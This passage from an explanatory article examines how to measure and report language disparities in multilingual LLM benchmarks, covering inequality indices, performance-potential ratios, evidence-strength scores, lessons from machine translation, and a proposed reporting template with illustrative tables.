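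Economists' measures of inequality have similar weaknesses. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all scores are equal and approaches 1 when one language has almost all of the total score. Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) object in *DEPART* that small Gini values can hide large gaps. In the invented table, Model A has a Gini coefficient of only 0.07, although its English and Yoruba scores differ by 26 points. The Sen welfare index corrects one of these weaknesses by multiplying the average by 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so a uniformly weak model can't get a high value. It gives Model A 77.7 and Model B 79.9, but these values are harder to interpret than the average and the lowest score.

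*DEPART* also tests whether differences between languages are more than noise. The researchers ran seven open models on 15 multilingual tests and checked whether the same languages were difficult for each model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median agreement was about 0.75, and the lowest was 0.31, on XCOPA. The differences are therefore not random errors by individual models, but they could still come from faults in the tests, as with French on MGSM.

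### Performance relative to what is possible

*Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Hu, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025) addresses a different problem, that languages often appear in different tests. Haitian Creole, for example, appears in only one of the paper's 11 datasets, the relatively easy XCOPA, so a plain average of published scores puts it among the ten best-served languages.

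Their method first estimates how much of each score is due to the language, the task and the model:

score = overall level + language effect + task effect + model effect + error

Leaving out the model effect and the error gives the performance potential, which is the score a typical model would get in that language on that task. Each model's actual score is then divided by it:

performance realization ratio = actual score / performance potential

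A ratio of 1.1 means that the model did 10% better than expected. After the adjustment for task difficulty, Haitian Creole falls to 34th place. Hu and colleagues measure inequality by dividing the standard deviation of a model's ratios by their mean. In their data on 13 models and model variants from 2023 or earlier, GPT-4's ratios were higher on average than mBERT's but also more uneven.

The measure's weakness is how it defines "potential". Suppose models typically score 90% in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba on the same task. A model with those scores has a ratio of 1 in both languages, so it counts as perfectly even, although Yoruba speakers get four times as many wrong answers. The measure is useful for finding models that do unusually well or badly in a language, but it can't show whether a model is good enough for anyone. It also assumes that a task is easier or harder than other tasks to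 the same degree in every language, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge may be false.

Such methods would be more reliable if more benchmarks published each model's score in each language. Hu and colleagues kept their model simple partly because many benchmarks report only averages over languages.

### How much evidence is there for a language?

To show which results rest on too few datasets, Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *Dataset Scarcity Limits Robust Evaluation of Multilingual Embedding Models*, propose an Evidence Strength Score for each combination of language and task. They developed it for embedding models, which turn texts into numbers for search and comparison, and applied it to Slavic languages. It is the mean of four parts:

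evidence strength = (availability + diversity + R + D) / 4

- Availability is the number of datasets divided by the number considered sufficient, with a maximum of 1.
- Diversity is the number of groups of datasets divided by the number of datasets. Datasets belong to the same group if models' scores on them are highly correlated.
- R is 1 if there are at least two groups, so that researchers can check whether the ranking of models depends on how they combine the scores. Otherwise it is 0.
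- D is 1 if, in addition, at least one group contains several datasets, so that researchers can swap one for another and see whether the ranking changes. Otherwise it is 0.

Many of the Slavic combinations had only one dataset or several closely correlated ones. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues stress that the score doesn't measure statistical confidence in a ranking.

The formula gives some odd results. Suppose four datasets count as sufficient. One dataset gets (0.25 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.31. Adding a second that closely resembles it lowers the score to 0.25, although the evidence is no weaker. Four unrelated datasets get 0.75, while four datasets in three groups get 0.94, because only the second set contains datasets that can be swapped. For most readers, the number of datasets and the number of unrelated groups would be more informative than the combined score.

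### Lessons from machine translation

Researchers in machine translation have compared systems across languages for decades. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who test multilingual language models are running into problems that translation researchers have already dealt with. The paper makes five recommendations, each with an experiment.

They advise using questions originally written in the target language or, where that isn't possible, measuring the quality of the translations. In their experiment, GPT-4o compared the replies of two small models, Aya Expanse 8B and Gemma 2 9B, to 250 prompts in each of five languages. Aya Expanse's win rate was 18 percentage points higher than Gemma's on the original prompts. The lead was 20 points when Google Translate had translated the prompts into another language and back, and 32 points when Aya Expanse 32B had done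 so. The larger lead might be because Aya Expanse 32B belongs to the same family as the winner, so it is risky to translate a test with a model whose developer will compete on it.

Kreutzer and colleagues compared Aya Expanse 8B with Qwen2.5 7B in 23 languages. Aya Expanse won by 49 points on average, but the results ranged from a 21-point loss in English to a 93-point win in Hebrew. A few Hebrew prompts were enough to show a significant difference, while 300 Chinese prompts were not. Most of the tests they surveyed have fewer than 500 prompts per language. In machine translation, about 1,500 texts are usually enough to rank even similar systems.

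One recommendation is to group results by whether the models support a language, and to publish scores for each language and task alongside any average. On a leaderboard of European languages, Mixtral-8x7B had the second-highest average over all the languages and tasks examined, but came fourth in languages with fewer than 10 million speakers. It also beat the overall winner, Qwen2-7B, on MMLU in every group of languages.

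Comparing results by type of prompt can explain such differences. In a sample of English, German, French and Chinese prompts, Qwen2.5 7B did better than Aya Expanse 8B on long prompts and in a category combining mathematics, machine learning and puzzles, even though it lost overall. Someone choosing a model for such problems could be misled by the overall result.

Finally, they ask researchers to publish exact prompts, code, settings and replies. On German exam questions, changing only the wording of an English instruction moved Aya Expanse 8B's score between 42.4% and 48.9%, and changed whether Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 9B came first. Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, can matter even more. At a temperature of 1, Aya Expanse beat Qwen by 43 points in Japanese, but at 0 it lost by 10. Kreutzer and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for their main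 comparison and report that this inflated Aya Expanse's lead, which readers could not have discovered from the averages.

### A reporting template

The developer already has most of what a reader needs, so publishing it costs little. The main expenses are running the model twice and paying people who know the languages.

| Item | What to publish | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scores by language | Every language, including English, with the average and the lowest score. State whether the average includes English. | No extra testing |
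| Both methods | Native-language and translate-test scores, the translation system, the prompts and the model settings | About twice as many model runs, plus one translation of the test that every model can share |
| Question origin | For each language, whether the questions are natively written, human-translated or machine-translated, and who checked them | A line of text for an existing test; thousands of dollars or more for a new one |
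| Answer extraction | The share of replies that the program couldn't read, by language and method, counted as wrong | Nothing for the rate; a few days of work to check samples by hand |
| Uncertainty | The number of questions and a 95% interval for each score | No extra runs; four times as many questions to halve the margin |
| Untested languages | Every language the developer says the model supports but for which it has no score | Nothing for the list |

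A test of 42 languages with 250 questions each requires 10,500 replies. Translate-test adds another 10,250, because the English questions don't need translating. Checking 30 replies in each language by hand, or 1,260 in total, takes about 21 hours at a minute each. Finding readers for all 42 languages would probably take longer than reading the replies.

The cost of new tests is harder to estimate. According to Slator's *What AI Translation Can Do to Improve Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) puts the total cost of benchmark development from 2021 to 2024 at more than $11 million. The paper's collection contains 2,024 benchmark studies, so the average is about $5,400 per study. A test like MultiLoKo, with 500 questions per language and several rounds of human checking, must cost far more.

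Part of the report for the invented Model B might look like this:

| Language | Native-language score | Translate-test score | Unreadable replies, native / translated | Question origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88 ± 4 | – | 0% / – | Written in English |
| Swahili | 84 ± 5 | 86 ± 4 | 0.4% / 0% | Human-translated |
| Yoruba | 68 ± 6 | 78 ± 5 | 6% / 0.4% | Human-translated |
| Igbo | Not tested | Not tested | – | – |

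Translation raises the Yoruba score by 10 points, but the extraction program couldn't read 6% of the Yoruba replies. If all of those were correct, the native-language score would be 74% and most of the gain would disappear. Without the column for unreadable replies, a developer might pay for a translation system when fixing the extraction program would have helped more.

The intervals in the table apply to each score separately. To compare the two methods, or two models, on the same questions, readers also need to know how many questions were answered correctly with only one of them. Developers can publish the result for each question number without the questions themselves, to keep the test out of training data.

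Adding a row for Igbo to the results takes almost no work, although a low score may make the model harder to market. Kreutzer and colleagues found that developers rarely report results for all the languages their models support, and sometimes don't say which languages of a benchmark they used. If a language has no test, a machine-translated one can provide a first estimate. Rajaee et al. (2025) consider this method not yet fully reliable but too useful to ignore. The report should therefore label such a score as machine-translated and leave it out of the average until a speaker of the language has checked a sample of the questions.
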